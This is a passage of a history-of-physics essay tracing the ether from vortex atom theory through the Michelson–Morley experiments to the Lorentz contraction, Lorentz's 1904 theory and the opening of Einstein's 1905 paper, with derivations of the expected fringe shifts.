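V = (Γ/4πR) × (ln(8R/a) − 1/4),

where Γ is proportional to the tube's strength. A ring that gains energy grows, and because R is in the denominator, a larger ring is slower. J. J. Thomson, who won a Cambridge prize for his work on vortices, drew the consequence in 1883. In the ordinary theory of gases, molecules move faster when the gas is heated. If they are vortex rings, they move more slowly. He proposed an experiment on gases passing through small openings to decide between the two, but apparently nobody did it.

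Sound was already known to travel faster in warmer air, at about 331 metres per second at 0 °C and about 343 at 20 °C. A gas whose molecules slow down on heating should instead carry sound more slowly as it warms, as the English engineer Osborne Reynolds objected in 1883. Maxwell had found another objection in 1877. A ring can vibrate in infinitely many ways, which was useful for explaining the colours of light, but the vibrations would absorb any heat supplied to the gas, so warming it would take an infinite amount of heat.

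J. J. Thomson answered Maxwell by denying that energy spreads evenly among all the possible vibrations. His theory also predicted a small departure from the simple gas law, in the direction experiments had shown, while the usual picture of elastic spheres predicted none.

Gravity was harder to explain. Tait wrote in 1876 that physicists must reject the vortex theory at once if anyone showed that it could not explain gravity. Kelvin had tried to revive LeSage's old scheme, with vortex rings in place of the hard particles that push bodies together. This version failed because most crystals have different properties in different directions, yet a crystal weighs the same whichever way it is turned. Hicks derived an attraction from hollow rings that pulsate, but his formula also implied a kind of matter that ordinary matter repels. Nobody proved that vortices could not explain gravity, so Tait's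 condition for rejecting the theory was never met.

In an 1896 lecture, FitzGerald proposed a solution to each difficulty. Atomic weights, for instance, implied that a mercury ring had 14 times the radius of a hydrogen ring, and so nearly 2,800 times the volume, which was far too much. FitzGerald suggested thicker rings, or vortices shaped like spheres or worms. Some of these speed up when they gain energy, which would also answer the objection about sound.

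Kragh concludes that the theory explained too much. It could in principle account for the weight of a chlorine atom, but it could have explained any other weight equally well.

### Why people kept working on it

Maxwell gave the best reason to admire the vortex atom theory. In 1875 he wrote that theorists could always add a new force to other atomic theories to fit a new fact, while a vortex atom, once set spinning, had all its properties fixed by the laws of the fluid. He added that the mathematical difficulties were enormous, but "the glory of surmounting them would be unique." This praise suited Kelvin's version better than later ones, because by 1883 Hicks was considering hollow rings and rings denser than the surrounding fluid, which again gave theorists properties to adjust.

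Others praised the theory for its beauty. Lodge thought one might almost dare to say that it deserved to be true, and Albert Michelson wrote in 1903 that it "ought to be true even if it is not." Its supporters blamed the lack of results on the difficulty of the mathematics. Tait expected that solving the general case of two colliding rings might take the best mathematicians in Europe two or three generations. He described the difficulty fairly, but such a long wait meant that no failure could count against the theory in his lifetime. Critics have since made similar complaints about string theory.

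Kelvin gave up the vortex atom theory around 1887. He had tried for years to prove that a vortex ring is stable, and came to believe that it would break up. He also could not derive electrical, chemical or gravitational forces from the theory. When the American physicist Silas Holman wrote to ask about it in the 1890s, Kelvin replied that he had abandoned with great regret the idea that "a mere configuration of motion suffices". J. J. Thomson had stopped using it as a literal theory of matter by about 1890, but he told Holman that he knew of nothing the theory was plainly incapable of explaining. Hicks continued to work on it until about 1898.

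*The Vortex Atom* describes this end as "abandonment by exhaustion", because no experiment ever proved the theory wrong. That is true of the programme as a whole, but the speed of sound counted heavily against the simple version with thin rings in a still fluid, and Kelvin's calculations undermined the permanence that had first attracted him. The version that nobody refuted let its supporters change the shape of the atom whenever they needed to.

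### What held the consensus in place

British physicists learned the mathematics of fluids and elastic solids early, and it gave them problems they could solve and publish. Kelvin told Stokes in 1857 that hydrodynamics was "to be the root of all physical science", and his prestige made vortices a respectable subject on which to start a career. In the 1830s Cauchy had needed an ether of particles to derive his equations. After 1864 physicists could calculate with Maxwell's equations without a mechanism, but they kept the habit of looking for one.

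The same ideas had much less success abroad. Helmholtz, whose theorem had started the work on vortex atoms, never mentioned them in his 1881 lecture on atoms. The Utrecht master's thesis *The Vortex Theory of Atoms* attributes this to certain values, shared by English physicists, that favoured the theory, and to German wariness of grand speculation after the Romantic philosophy of nature earlier in the century. French and German physicists knew the same experiments, but until the late 1880s most of them used theories in which electric forces act directly at a distance. So the evidence alone did not lead physicists to look for electricity in the ether.

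Religion also played a part. Torretti cites the historian Geoffrey Cantor, who showed that many scientists thought ethers supported Christian or spiritualist beliefs. Kelvin pointed out that vortex atoms could only have come from "an act of creative power", since nothing in the fluid could make one. Tait agreed in 1871, but four years later, in a popular book with the physicist Balfour Stewart, he argued for a fluid that was not quite perfect, so that vortices could form without a miracle. He and Stewart wanted to show that science supported belief in an unseen world. The theory could fit either view of how vortices formed, which suggests that religion made scientists more willing to accept the ether but did not determine its physics. Larmor and J. J. Thomson gave up vortex atoms for physical reasons and kept the ether.

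Poincaré gave the best argument for believing in an ether, at a congress in Paris in 1900. Light from a distant star takes years to reach the earth. After it leaves the star and before it arrives, it must be somewhere, supported, so to speak, by some material. He also argued more abstractly from ordinary mechanics, in which the state of the world at one moment depends on its state just before. If there were only matter, with nothing in between, a mark on a photographic plate tonight would depend on what the star was doing years ago, and the rule would fail.

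The argument shows that a complete description of the world has to include something in the space between the star and the earth, but not that this something is a material. Torretti objects that physicists can assign an electric and a magnetic strength to every point of space at every moment without supposing that any substance is there. Those strengths are then part of the state of the world, and each state depends on the one before, as Poincaré's rule requires. Faraday had proposed something close to this in 1846.

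Poincaré was less committed to the ether than the argument suggests. In 1889 he had written that it hardly mattered whether the ether really existed, since the essential thing was that everything happened as if it did. He added that physicists would doubtless one day discard it as useless.

### The cost and the yield

The most valuable result was Maxwell's equations, which Maxwell reached through a model he soon stopped taking literally. The vortex programme also produced a good deal of mathematics. By 1879 its practitioners had established the basic laws of vortices in a perfect fluid, according to *Vortices and atoms in the Maxwellian era*, and mathematicians still study knots, another of its subjects.

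It also helped with the electron. J. J. Thomson pictured lines of electric force as thin vortices that end on atoms, which helped him think of charge as coming in separate units. In 1904 he worked out how electrons might arrange themselves inside an atom by adapting the stability calculations he had made for vortex rings two decades earlier.

The main drawback of believing in the ether was that able people spent their time on mechanisms that no experiment could tell apart, and on atoms whose properties they could not calculate. The belief also encouraged them to treat electric charge as a by-product of the ether until the 1890s, when chemists and physicists studying currents in liquids and gases had growing evidence that charge came in particles. The belief does not seem to have stopped anyone from making a discovery that was within reach. Heinrich Hertz, who first produced and detected Maxwell's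 waves in the late 1880s, wondered whether all things were made from the ether.

### Could critics have removed the ether by the 1850s?

Torretti asks whether philosophers could have got rid of the ether half a century earlier than Einstein. He imagines an energetic department of the history and philosophy of science at Cambridge in about 1850. Its members would have known Newton's rule against hypotheses and read Faraday's letter, and by about 1855 they could have seen that the ether was groundless and unnecessary. Physicists who calculated with forces already had the mathematics for quantities spread through empty space.

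Torretti doubts that such a department would have worked. Whewell, as Master of Trinity College, would have had great influence over who joined it, and he approved of hypotheses that made successful predictions. Philosophers also usually defer to eminent scientists, as Torretti thinks they generally should. Kelvin knew Newton's methods and Faraday's discoveries as well as anyone, and he defended the ether for another fifty years. Torretti also blames an old habit of thinking that whatever acts must be a thing. He concedes that most historians consider the ether fruitful, and that it perhaps survived for about as long as it should have.

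The date is the weakest part of his case. In 1855 nobody had the equations that would make an ether unnecessary, and Maxwell found the crucial term in them by thinking about an elastic ether. If critics of the ether had won the argument then, they might have delayed the theory that later made their position tenable. They would have had a better case after 1865, when Maxwell's equations no longer depended on any mechanism. But the equations give light a single speed, and a speed has to be relative to something. Maxwell and his followers took it to be relative to the ether, and anyone who rejected the ether would have needed another answer.

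## 1879 to 1887: Michelson's experiments

If the speed in Maxwell's equations was the speed of light through the ether, careful measurements of light should reveal how fast the earth moves through the ether. In March 1879, eight months before he died, Maxwell wrote to David Todd at the Nautical Almanac Office in Washington that the only way he knew to measure the solar system's motion through the ether was to observe the moons of Jupiter.

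These moons pass into the planet's shadow at regular intervals, so they work as a clock nearly 800 million kilometres away. An astronomer on earth sees each eclipse about 43 minutes late on average, because the light takes that long to arrive. If the solar system moves through the ether at 30 kilometres per second, the delay should be a quarter of a second shorter when Jupiter lies ahead, since the earth is moving to meet the light. About six years later, when Jupiter has reached the opposite side of the sky, it should be a quarter of a second longer. The light travels only one way, so no return journey cancels the effect. George Stokes, who passed the letter to the Royal Society after Maxwell's death, guessed that the effect might be about half a second. Todd expected to wait a long time for accurate enough tables of the moons.

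Maxwell thought a test on the ground was hopeless, because light's return journey leaves an effect of only one part in a hundred million. He was right that nobody could detect so small an effect by timing light. In 1879 Albert Michelson, a young officer in the United States Navy, made one of the best measurements of the speed of light, with an uncertainty of about 50 kilometres per second. To detect the effect, he would have needed to measure the speed to within 3 metres per second.

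Michelson took up the problem in Germany. In *The relative motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous ether* (1881) he accepted Maxwell's physics and his figure of one part in a hundred million, but argued that the effect, if it existed, was "easily measurable" with the wavelength of yellow light as the standard. He had thought of a better way to measure, though nobody had learned anything new about the ether in the two years since Maxwell's letter.

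### Comparing two beams

Michelson's instrument, which physicists now call an interferometer, splits a beam of light with a glass plate set at 45 degrees, which reflects part of the light and lets the rest through. The two halves travel along arms at right angles to each other, reflect from mirrors at the ends, and return to the plate. They then go on together into a small telescope, where they form fringes. The instrument does not measure how long the light takes to make the trip.

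An observer can detect a difference of one part in a hundred million by measuring it in wavelengths of light. An arm 1.2 metres long holds about 2 million wavelengths of yellow light, and the light travels along it twice, so the path is about 4 million wavelengths long. A hundred-millionth of that is 0.04 of a wavelength. Shifts of about that size are visible, and a longer arm produces a larger shift.

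Michelson did not need to make the two arms equal to within a wavelength, which nobody could do, because a fixed difference between them only affects the fringes' starting position. A quarter turn of the instrument swaps the directions of the arms, so the one that pointed along the earth's motion points across it. If there is an ether wind, the fringes should move as the instrument turns.

### The two travel times

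An ether wind would delay both beams, but it would delay the one travelling along the wind more. For comparison, suppose two people who can swim at 5 kilometres per hour are in a river flowing at 3. One swims a kilometre upstream and back. She makes 2 kilometres per hour against the current and 8 with it, so she takes 37½ minutes. The other swims a kilometre straight across the river and back. He has to aim partly upstream to avoid drifting down, so he crosses at only 4 kilometres per hour and takes 30 minutes. In still water, each would have taken 24 minutes.

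For light, let D be the length of each arm, c the speed of light in the ether and v the speed of the instrument through it. Along the motion, the round trip takes the same time as in Maxwell's argument:

time along = (2D/c) × 1/(1 − v²/c²).

Across the motion, the mirror moves sideways by vt while the light is on its way to it for a time t. The light therefore travels along the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are D and vt, so (ct)² = D² + (vt)², which gives t = D/√(c² − v²). The way back takes just as long:

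time across = (2D/c) × 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

Since v²/c² is tiny, the first time is very nearly (2D/c)(1 + v²/c²) and the second is (2D/c)(1 + v²/2c²). The beam along the motion therefore arrives later by (D/c)(v²/c²), which is the time light takes to travel a distance of Dv²/c². A quarter turn exchanges the arms and reverses the difference, so the total change is twice as large. Dividing by the wavelength λ gives the shift as a fraction of one band:

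fringe shift = 2Dv²/(λc²).

In the 1887 experiment D was about 11 metres, or 2 × 10⁷ wavelengths of yellow light. With v²/c² = 10⁻⁸, the expected shift was

2 × (2 × 10⁷) × 10⁻⁸ = 0.4 of a band.

The corresponding change in travel time is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ seconds.

Cassini and Levinas list seven assumptions behind the formula and warn that there may be more. These include the assumptions that the ether is roughly at rest relative to the sun, that the earth does not carry it along, and that the arms of the instrument keep their length as it turns. An experimenter in the 1880s would hardly have thought to question the last of these.

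### Berlin and Potsdam, 1881

The Berlin firm of Schmidt and Haensch built Michelson's first instrument, and Alexander Graham Bell paid for the work. Michelson covered its brass arms, each about a metre long, with paper boxes to keep the temperature even. He calculated that a difference of a hundredth of a degree between the arms would move the fringes three times as far as the ether wind should.

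Vibration was the greater problem. Michelson set the instrument on a stone pier at the Physical Institute in Berlin but could not work there by day. With the mirrors halfway along the arms, he could measure the fringes only after midnight, and then only now and again. With the mirrors at the ends, he could see the fringes only occasionally. He moved to the astrophysical observatory at Potsdam. The ordinary piers there were not steady enough either, so he set up the instrument in a cellar whose walls were the foundation of a telescope. Even there, someone stamping on the pavement 100 metres away made the fringes disappear.

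Michelson calculated that the earth's orbital motion should move the fringes by 0.08 of a band. He also allowed for the motion of the sun, which astronomers thought was moving towards the constellation Hercules. In early April the earth's orbital motion pointed roughly the same way. He expected a shift of 0.16 of a band if the two speeds were about equal and 0.048 if the sun's was small, and he settled on an estimate of about a tenth.

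Michelson turned the instrument twenty times and noted the position of a dark fringe in eight directions on each turn. Touching the telescope's measuring screw shook the fringes, so he judged their position by eye against a scale, to the nearest twelfth of a band. The fringes also jumped each time the arms reached one particular direction. He traced this to the support, because turning the support through a quarter circle moved the direction of the jump by the same amount. He replaced the bad readings with the average of their neighbours.

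According to the theory, the north–south readings should have differed from the east–west ones by about 0.1 of a band, and the two diagonal directions should not have differed at all. Michelson found differences of 0.022 and 0.034 respectively, so the larger one appeared where there should have been none. He noticed that the readings drifted steadily in one direction during each turn. After he subtracted this drift, differences of 0.004 and 0.015 remained, which he attributed to error. He concluded that there was no shift and that the hypothesis of a stationary ether "is erroneous".

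Michelson ended his paper by quoting a passage that Stokes had written in 1846. Stokes had been unable to find any experiment that would distinguish his own theory, in which the earth carries the ether along, from Fresnel's, in which the ether stays behind, and he had wished for "some decisive experiment" between them. By quoting this, Michelson implied that he had made such an experiment and that the result supported Stokes's theory.

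### An error that halved the effect

Michelson had wrongly assumed that the ether wind did not delay the beam travelling across it, as though the second swimmer could cross the river in the 24 minutes he would need in still water. The wind delays that beam half as much as it delays the other, so the true difference is half what Michelson had calculated, and the expected shift was 0.04 of a band, not 0.08.

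The French physicist Alfred Potier pointed this out to him in Paris in the winter of 1881. Cassini and Levinas report that Potier overcorrected, concluding that there should be no shift. If Potier had been right, no instrument of this kind could have detected the ether wind. Michelson published the correct value in 1882, and Hendrik Lorentz worked it out independently in 1886 in a long analysis of the experiment.

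The correction greatly weakened the Potsdam result. Michelson's lower estimate, for a sun that hardly moves, fell from 0.048 to 0.024, and his uncorrected readings had shown a difference of 0.022. Each reading was accurate only to a twelfth of a band, which is twice the whole effect of the orbital motion. Averaging many readings reduces such errors, but not when the support is bending and the fringes are drifting. The first announcement that experiment had refuted a stationary ether was therefore premature, although the method was sound.

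### Why they tried again

Michelson went on to teach in Cleveland, Ohio, where he worked with Edward Morley, a chemist at the neighbouring Western Reserve University. In 1886 they confirmed Fresnel's formula for light in moving water. In *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* (1887), they divided Fresnel's theory into two hypotheses. The first is that the ether is at rest everywhere except inside transparent bodies. The second is that inside those bodies it moves at the fraction of their speed given by Fresnel's formula. They regarded the second as "fully proved" by Fizeau's work and their own, and set out to test the first.

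Michelson and Morley recognized that experiments with water and glass did not show how ether behaves in the earth, which is opaque. They granted that ether can pass through metal, citing Lorentz's argument from the barometer, a closed tube of mercury with an empty space at the top. When the barometer is tilted, mercury fills the space, so if the ether there cannot be compressed, it must escape through the metal tube or the mercury. But this does not show that the ether escapes without resistance, and even a slight resistance might have a large effect over the whole width of the earth. They quoted Lorentz's advice to determine by experiment whether the ether at the earth's surface is at rest, and not to be guided by how probable or simple either hypothesis seems.

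### A stone floating on mercury

They built the new instrument on a sandstone slab 1.5 metres square and 0.3 metres thick, which must have weighed about a tonne and a half. The slab rested on a ring-shaped wooden float in an iron trough of mercury, on a low brick pier. A pin kept the float centred without bearing any weight. The heavy stone and the mercury damped vibration, and a light push could start the slab turning without bending it. Shankland (1974) reproduces a photograph of the apparatus found in 1968 in one of Michelson's notebooks.

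Michelson and Morley lengthened the arms without building a larger slab by putting four metal mirrors at each corner and sending each beam back and forth between them. Each beam travelled about 22 metres in all, roughly ten times as far as in 1881, so the expected shift was also roughly ten times as large. A wooden cover over the mirrors and glass kept out draughts and sudden changes of temperature.

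They then had to make the two paths equal. White light gives the best fringes for measuring because one fringe stands out from the rest, but the fringes appear only when the paths match to within a few wavelengths. They first measured the paths with a light wooden rod and a steel scale to a tenth of a millimetre, which is nearly 200 wavelengths. Next they lit the instrument with yellow sodium light, whose fringes remain visible at a much larger mismatch, and made those fringes as sharp as possible. Finally they went back to white light and turned a fine screw very slowly until coloured fringes appeared. One full turn changed the path by almost 1,000 wavelengths.

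### Thirty-six turns in July

Michelson and Morley took their readings around noon on 8, 9 and 11 July 1887, and around six in the evening on 8, 9 and 12 July. In each session they turned the slab six times, at six minutes a turn. The lamp and the telescope turned with the slab, so the observer had to walk round with it. At each of sixteen marks round the trough, he set a cross-wire on the clearest fringe and someone noted the reading. They never stopped the slab to take a reading, because the strain of stopping disturbed the fringes for at least half a minute. The whole experiment consisted of 36 turns, which took a little over three and a half hours.

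Around noon on 8 July the fringes drifted by about 0.6 of a fringe width during an average turn, more than the effect that Michelson and Morley were looking for. At noon the next day the fringes drifted the other way. Drift of this kind runs steadily in one direction during a turn, while an ether wind would move the fringes back and forth twice per turn, because half a turn puts each arm back on the same line. Michelson and Morley therefore averaged the readings taken half a turn apart and looked for a regular rise and fall on top of the drift.

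Michelson and Morley found almost no shift. They plotted the noon and evening results as two curves and added the curves the theory predicted, drawn at one-eighth of their size. Even at that scale, the predicted curves varied much more than the measured ones. They judged that any shift due to the ether could not be much more than 0.01 of a band. In August Michelson wrote to the English physicist Lord Rayleigh that the result was "decidedly negative". He reported that the largest displacement was 0.02 of a band, that the average was much less than 0.01, and that the displacements did not occur in the directions the theory predicted.

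The measurements showed some variation, which believers in an ether wind have sometimes emphasized. Cassini and Levinas acknowledge a systematic trend in the data, but cite a 1982 statistical analysis that found the readings compatible with no wind.

| | Potsdam, 1881 | Cleveland, 1887 |
|---|---|---|
| D, half the path of each beam | 1.2 metres | 11 metres |
| D in wavelengths of yellow light | 2 million | 20 million |
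| Shift expected from the orbital motion, as published | 0.08 of a band | 0.4 of a band |
| The same, by the correct formula | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Finest division of the scale | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Shift found | 0.022 and 0.034 before allowing for drift, 0.004 and 0.015 after | less than 0.02, probably less than 0.01 |

### From a shift to a speed

Michelson and Morley stated the result cautiously. The shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected 0.4 of a band, and probably less than a fortieth. They converted this into a limit on the speed of the ether wind. Because the shift is proportional to the square of the speed, a shift of one-twentieth of the expected size corresponds to a speed of

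√(1/20) = 0.22

times the orbital speed, and a fortieth corresponds to √(1/40) = 0.16 times. They rounded these up. The earth's speed relative to the ether around it was certainly less than a quarter of its orbital speed, or 7.5 kilometres per second, and probably less than a sixth, or 5 kilometres per second.

The shift is proportional to the square of the speed, so the limit on the speed is much looser than the limit on the shift. Lowering the limit on the speed by a factor of ten would require detecting a shift a hundred times smaller. This did not matter much in 1887, because the theory being tested predicted a wind of 30 kilometres per second, far above the smallest the instrument could detect.

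### What they thought they had refuted

Michelson and Morley concluded that any motion of the earth relative to the ether must be small, "quite small enough entirely to refute Fresnel's explanation of aberration." Fresnel had assumed that the ether passes freely through the earth, and they had not detected this flow. They still accepted his formula for light in moving water, so in their view the experiment had refuted only part of his theory.

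Michelson and Morley did not conclude that Stokes was right, because Lorentz had shown in 1886 that the flow Stokes needed was impossible. Lorentz had proposed a compromise in which the ether flows without rotating but may slide past the ground, and Fresnel's formula holds inside transparent bodies. Michelson and Morley remarked that if their result meant the ether was at rest relative to the ground, Lorentz's theory failed as well. The three best accounts of how the ether moves near the earth were all in difficulty, and Michelson and Morley did not propose another.

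Cassini and Levinas criticize the common description of the experiment as a crucial test between Fresnel's and Stokes's theories, since Michelson and Morley never presented it that way. This is true of the 1887 paper, but Michelson came close to doing so in 1881 when he quoted Stokes's wish for a decisive experiment. By 1887 he knew that Stokes's theory had problems.

Michelson and Morley never suggested in the paper that there might be no ether. They took its existence for granted and set out to learn how it moved. Cassini and Levinas add that the two men were equally sure the earth goes round the sun, and that this determined how they interpreted the result. In the seventeenth century, when the earth's motion was still in dispute, the most natural conclusion from the same result would have been that the earth stands still.

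### The repetitions they did not make

Michelson and Morley noted that they had considered only the earth's motion round the sun. The solar system might also be moving through the ether, and the two motions might have cancelled by chance in July, when they ran the experiment. They thought "the chances are much against it", but planned to repeat the experiment every three months to remove the doubt.

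Michelson and Morley never took the readings for the other seasons, which would have shown whether the solar system's motion had cancelled the earth's in July. If the solar system was moving at 30 kilometres per second in exactly the opposite direction to the earth's orbital motion that month, the earth would have been briefly at rest in the ether and the fringes would not have moved. By October the two motions would have been at right angles, giving a combined speed of 42 kilometres per second and a shift of up to 0.8 of a band. In January they would have added up to 60 kilometres per second, giving a shift of up to 1.6 bands.

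Michelson and Morley may have lost interest in the plan before they published it. In a supplement to the same paper, they called it "hopeless" to look for the solar system's motion with optical experiments at the surface of the earth. They suspected that the earth carries the ether near the ground along with it, in which case measurements in October would have given the same result as those in July. They thought an instrument on top of an isolated mountain might detect an ether wind, and advised anyone who tried this to use a glass cover or none, presumably because ether might not pass freely through wood.

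In the supplement, Michelson and Morley also looked for ways to time light in one direction, which would give an effect proportional to v/c. One idea was to place two mirrors far apart, spin them at the same speed, and send a beam of light from each to the other. Light-sensitive selenium cells connected to a telephone would turn the flickering beams into a sound, and the experimenter would adjust the apparatus until the sound stopped. Twelve hours later, when the earth's rotation had turned the apparatus round, the sound should return. They considered the difficulties purely mechanical. The last method was to time the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, which Maxwell had raised with Todd eight years earlier. They hoped that better measurements of brightness at the Harvard observatory would make it accurate enough. But they gave up the search for the ether wind and used their interferometer to establish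 the wavelength of light as a standard of length.

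## 1887 to 1933: what the null result settled and what it left open

Michelson and Morley's result showed that at least one assumption behind the predicted fringe shift was false, but it did not show which. Physicists soon had two reasonable ways to keep the ether despite the result, so the experiment was not a decisive test of the ether. The earth might carry the nearby ether along, as Stokes had supposed, or the instrument might change shape as it turned, by just enough to hide the ether wind. In 1905 Albert Einstein offered a third explanation, in which there is no ether and therefore no ether wind.

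Any theory of light also had to account for aberration and for Fizeau's experiment with moving water. The table includes the Swiss physicist Walter Ritz's 1908 theory, which has no ether. In it, light leaves its source at a fixed speed relative to the source, like a bullet from a gun.

| Theory | Aberration | Fizeau's moving water | Michelson and Morley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ether at rest, and moving matter carries none of it | Yes | No, it predicts no shift | No |
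| Ether at rest, with partial drag inside transparent bodies (Fresnel) | Yes | Yes | No, it predicts 0.4 of a band |
| Full drag (Stokes) | Only with an impossible flow or a hugely compressed ether | Only by borrowing Fresnel's coefficient | Yes |
| Ether at rest, and moving bodies contract (FitzGerald and Lorentz) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No ether, light has the same speed for every observer (Einstein) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
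| No ether, light's speed depends on its source (Ritz) | Yes | Very hard to explain | Yes |

The 1887 null result counted against Fresnel's theory, the most successful ether theory until then, and against any other theory in which the ether moves past the ground at 30 kilometres per second while solid bodies keep their shape. It weakened the case for the ether's existence only indirectly, by undermining Fresnel's version.

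The obvious way to reconcile the ether with the null result was to suppose that the earth dragged the nearby ether fully along with it. In *Letter to George F. Fitzgerald from Sir Oliver Lodge*, Lodge wrote that many experiments fitted either Fresnel's law or an ether stagnant near the earth, but that Michelson and Morley's required the second. He asked FitzGerald to wait for his "spinning disk" experiment, in which he spun two large steel discs close together and sent light both ways round the gap between them. If the steel had dragged the ether, one beam would have gained on the other, but in 1893 he reported no such effect.

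A supporter of Stokes could still argue that a steel disc was too small to drag the ether, and that only something as large as the earth could. In 1925 Michelson and Henry Gale tested the earth itself. They sent light beams in opposite directions round a rectangle of pipe about 300 by 600 metres and detected the earth's rotation (Gezari 2009, *Experimental Basis for Special Relativity in the Photon Sector*). An ether that turned with the earth would have produced no shift in the interference fringes. The shift they saw matches the predictions of both relativity and an ether at rest.

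### Shrinking by one part in 200 million

FitzGerald, who had built the model of wheels and rubber bands, proposed the change of shape in a short letter printed in the American journal *Science* in May 1889. He called it "almost the only hypothesis" that could reconcile Michelson and Morley's result with the earlier experiments. He suggested that the length of a body changes according to whether it moves along its length or across it, by an amount that depends on the square of the ratio of its speed to the speed of light.

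Hardly anyone noticed the letter. According to Brown's *The origins of length contraction*, FitzGerald was not sure it had appeared, and historians overlooked it until 1967. FitzGerald promoted the idea in lectures and conversation, but in 1894 he told Hendrik Lorentz that people had "rather laughed at" him for it. A Cambridge physicist who heard it that year later recalled with regret that FitzGerald's listeners had taken it for the baseless guess of a brilliant Irishman.

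Lorentz had reached the same idea on his own. In August 1892 he wrote to Lord Rayleigh that he was totally at a loss to explain the null result. That November, in *The Relative Motion of the Earth and the Aether*, he reported that after a long search he had found only one way to save Fresnel's ether, to suppose that a solid body's length depends on its direction of motion.

Suppose that a body moving through the ether at speed v shrinks along its direction of motion to √(1 − v²/c²) of its length and keeps its width. The arm of the interferometer that points along the motion then has length D√(1 − v²/c²) instead of D, and the light's return trip takes

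time along = (2D√(1 − v²/c²)/c) × 1/(1 − v²/c²) = (2D/c) × 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

This is exactly the time that light takes on the arm lying across the motion. The two beams therefore stay in step whichever way the instrument points, at any speed below that of light, and the fringes do not move. In 1892 Lorentz gave the shrinking only as v²/2c², an approximation that holds at small speeds.

At the earth's orbital speed, the contraction is one part in 200 million. It shortens the earth's diameter by about 6 centimetres and the sandstone slab in Cleveland by about an eightieth of a wavelength of light. The beams crossed the slab many times, so this would have been enough to cancel the expected shift of 0.4 of a band. Nobody could check the contraction with a ruler, because the ruler would shrink too. Lorentz pointed out that the only way to detect the contraction was to compare two rods at right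 angles by interference, which would repeat Michelson's experiment. He concluded that the experiment "loses its verification power" for the question Michelson had asked, but anyone who assumed Fresnel's ether could treat it as a measurement of how much bodies contract.

### Why a solid might shrink

Both men had a physical reason. A solid's size and shape depend on the forces between its molecules. Physicists already thought that the ether transmitted electric forces. If it also transmitted molecular forces, motion through the ether might alter them and so change the solid's shape.

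FitzGerald knew that the English physicist Oliver Heaviside had worked out in 1888 how motion changes a charge's electric field. At a given distance, the field straight ahead of the charge and behind it is weaker than that of a charge at rest by the factor 1 − v²/c², and the field to the sides is stronger by the factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²). In January 1889, a few months before his letter to *Science*, FitzGerald suggested to Heaviside that this might apply to the forces between molecules.

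Lorentz calculated how a set of charged particles that hold one another in balance would have to be arranged to balance while moving through the ether. He found the original arrangement, shortened along the direction of motion by exactly the fraction needed to explain Michelson's result. He did not give this much weight, because nobody knew whether molecular forces behave like electric ones, and he thought it impossible to verify the hypothesis while those forces were unknown.

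Brown emphasizes that Michelson and Morley's result fixes only the ratio of a moving body's width to its length, which has to grow by the factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²). A body could meet this condition without contracting, by keeping its length and getting wider, or it could shorten a little and widen a little. Lorentz mentioned widening in 1892 and listed several possibilities in his 1895 book. Brown suspects that FitzGerald also had all these possibilities in mind, since he never used the word "contraction" even in his letters.

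### Lorentz's theory of 1904

If motion through the ether squeezes solids, it ought to have other effects. Glass under pressure splits light into two beams, as Iceland crystal does, so a contracted piece of glass might do the same. Lord Rayleigh looked for this in 1902 and the American physicist DeWitt Brace in 1904, and neither found it. In 1903 Frederick Trouton and H. R. Noble tried electricity. They hung a charged capacitor, a pair of plates with opposite charges, from a fine thread. If the charges were moving through the ether they would act as currents, and the magnetic forces between them would turn the plates with a twisting force of

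U (v²/c²) sin 2α,

where U is the electrical energy stored and α is the angle between the motion and a line perpendicular to the plates. The suspension was sensitive enough to respond to this force, but the plates did not turn.

Physicists risked needing a new hypothesis to explain each of these results. Poincaré had complained in 1900 that they had needed one for Michelson's experiment and might need another for each new fact. Lorentz (1904), in *Electromagnetic Phenomena in a System Moving with Any Velocity*, agreed that inventing a special hypothesis for each result was "somewhat artificial". He set out to show from a few general assumptions, without neglecting small terms, that motion through the ether leaves many electromagnetic effects unchanged.

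Lorentz assumed that electrons are spherical at rest and flatten when they move. He also assumed that all other forces between particles change with motion as electric forces do. These assumptions imply that a solid body contracts by itself when it moves. For every arrangement of charges and light in a system at rest, he derived a matching arrangement in the same system when it moves, with light and dark in corresponding places.

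The matching relies on a change of variables that physicists now call the Lorentz transformation. In modern notation, for motion at speed v along the x direction,

x′ = γ(x − vt), t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

The first equation contains the contraction. The second replaces time with Lorentz's "local time", which depends on where an event happens. At the earth's orbital speed, the local times of two places a kilometre apart along the direction of motion differ by about a third of a billionth of a second.

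Lorentz regarded local time as a mathematical aid, but Poincaré had noticed in 1900 that it has a physical meaning. Two people moving together through the ether at speed v, a distance x apart, can set their clocks by exchanging light signals. If they assume that the light takes equally long each way, their clocks will be out of step by half the difference between the actual travel times, x/(c − v) and x/(c + v). This error is very nearly vx/c², so they unknowingly set their clocks to local time. As Torretti says, the theory makes little sense unless real clocks in a moving laboratory behave like this, and Lorentz later gave Einstein the credit for seeing it.

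Lorentz's 1904 theory was not quite complete. Its equations allowed an extra factor multiplying every length and time, and his argument that this factor must equal 1 was too roundabout to convince Poincaré, who gave a better one in 1905. Ten years later Lorentz said he had not shown that the principle of relativity was exactly and universally true. With Poincaré's correction, however, the theory predicts that no experiment, however precise, can reveal a laboratory's uniform motion through the ether.

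In 1878 the predicted effects of a stationary ether were too small to measure, but in 1887 Michelson and Morley could have detected them. By 1905 Lorentz's ether had no detectable consequences that would distinguish it from empty space, so it had become untestable in principle. The theory built around it still made many predictions, including how an electron's mass grows with speed. In lectures in 1910, Lorentz asked whether it still made sense to talk about an ether that retained only enough substance to fix a system of coordinates.

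### What Einstein changed

In August 1899, Einstein wrote to his future wife, Mileva Marić, that the word "ether" had led people to imagine a medium whose motion they could discuss, but that he did not believe statements about that motion had physical meaning.

Einstein began *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* (1905) with a magnet and a coil of wire. According to the ether theory, if the magnet moves and the coil stays still, the magnet creates an electric field that drives a current through the wire. If the coil moves and the magnet stays still, there is no electric field, and a different force on the charges in the wire drives the current. Yet the current is the same in both cases as long as the relative motion is the same. The theory gave two explanations of what looked like one phenomenon, depending on which object was really at rest.

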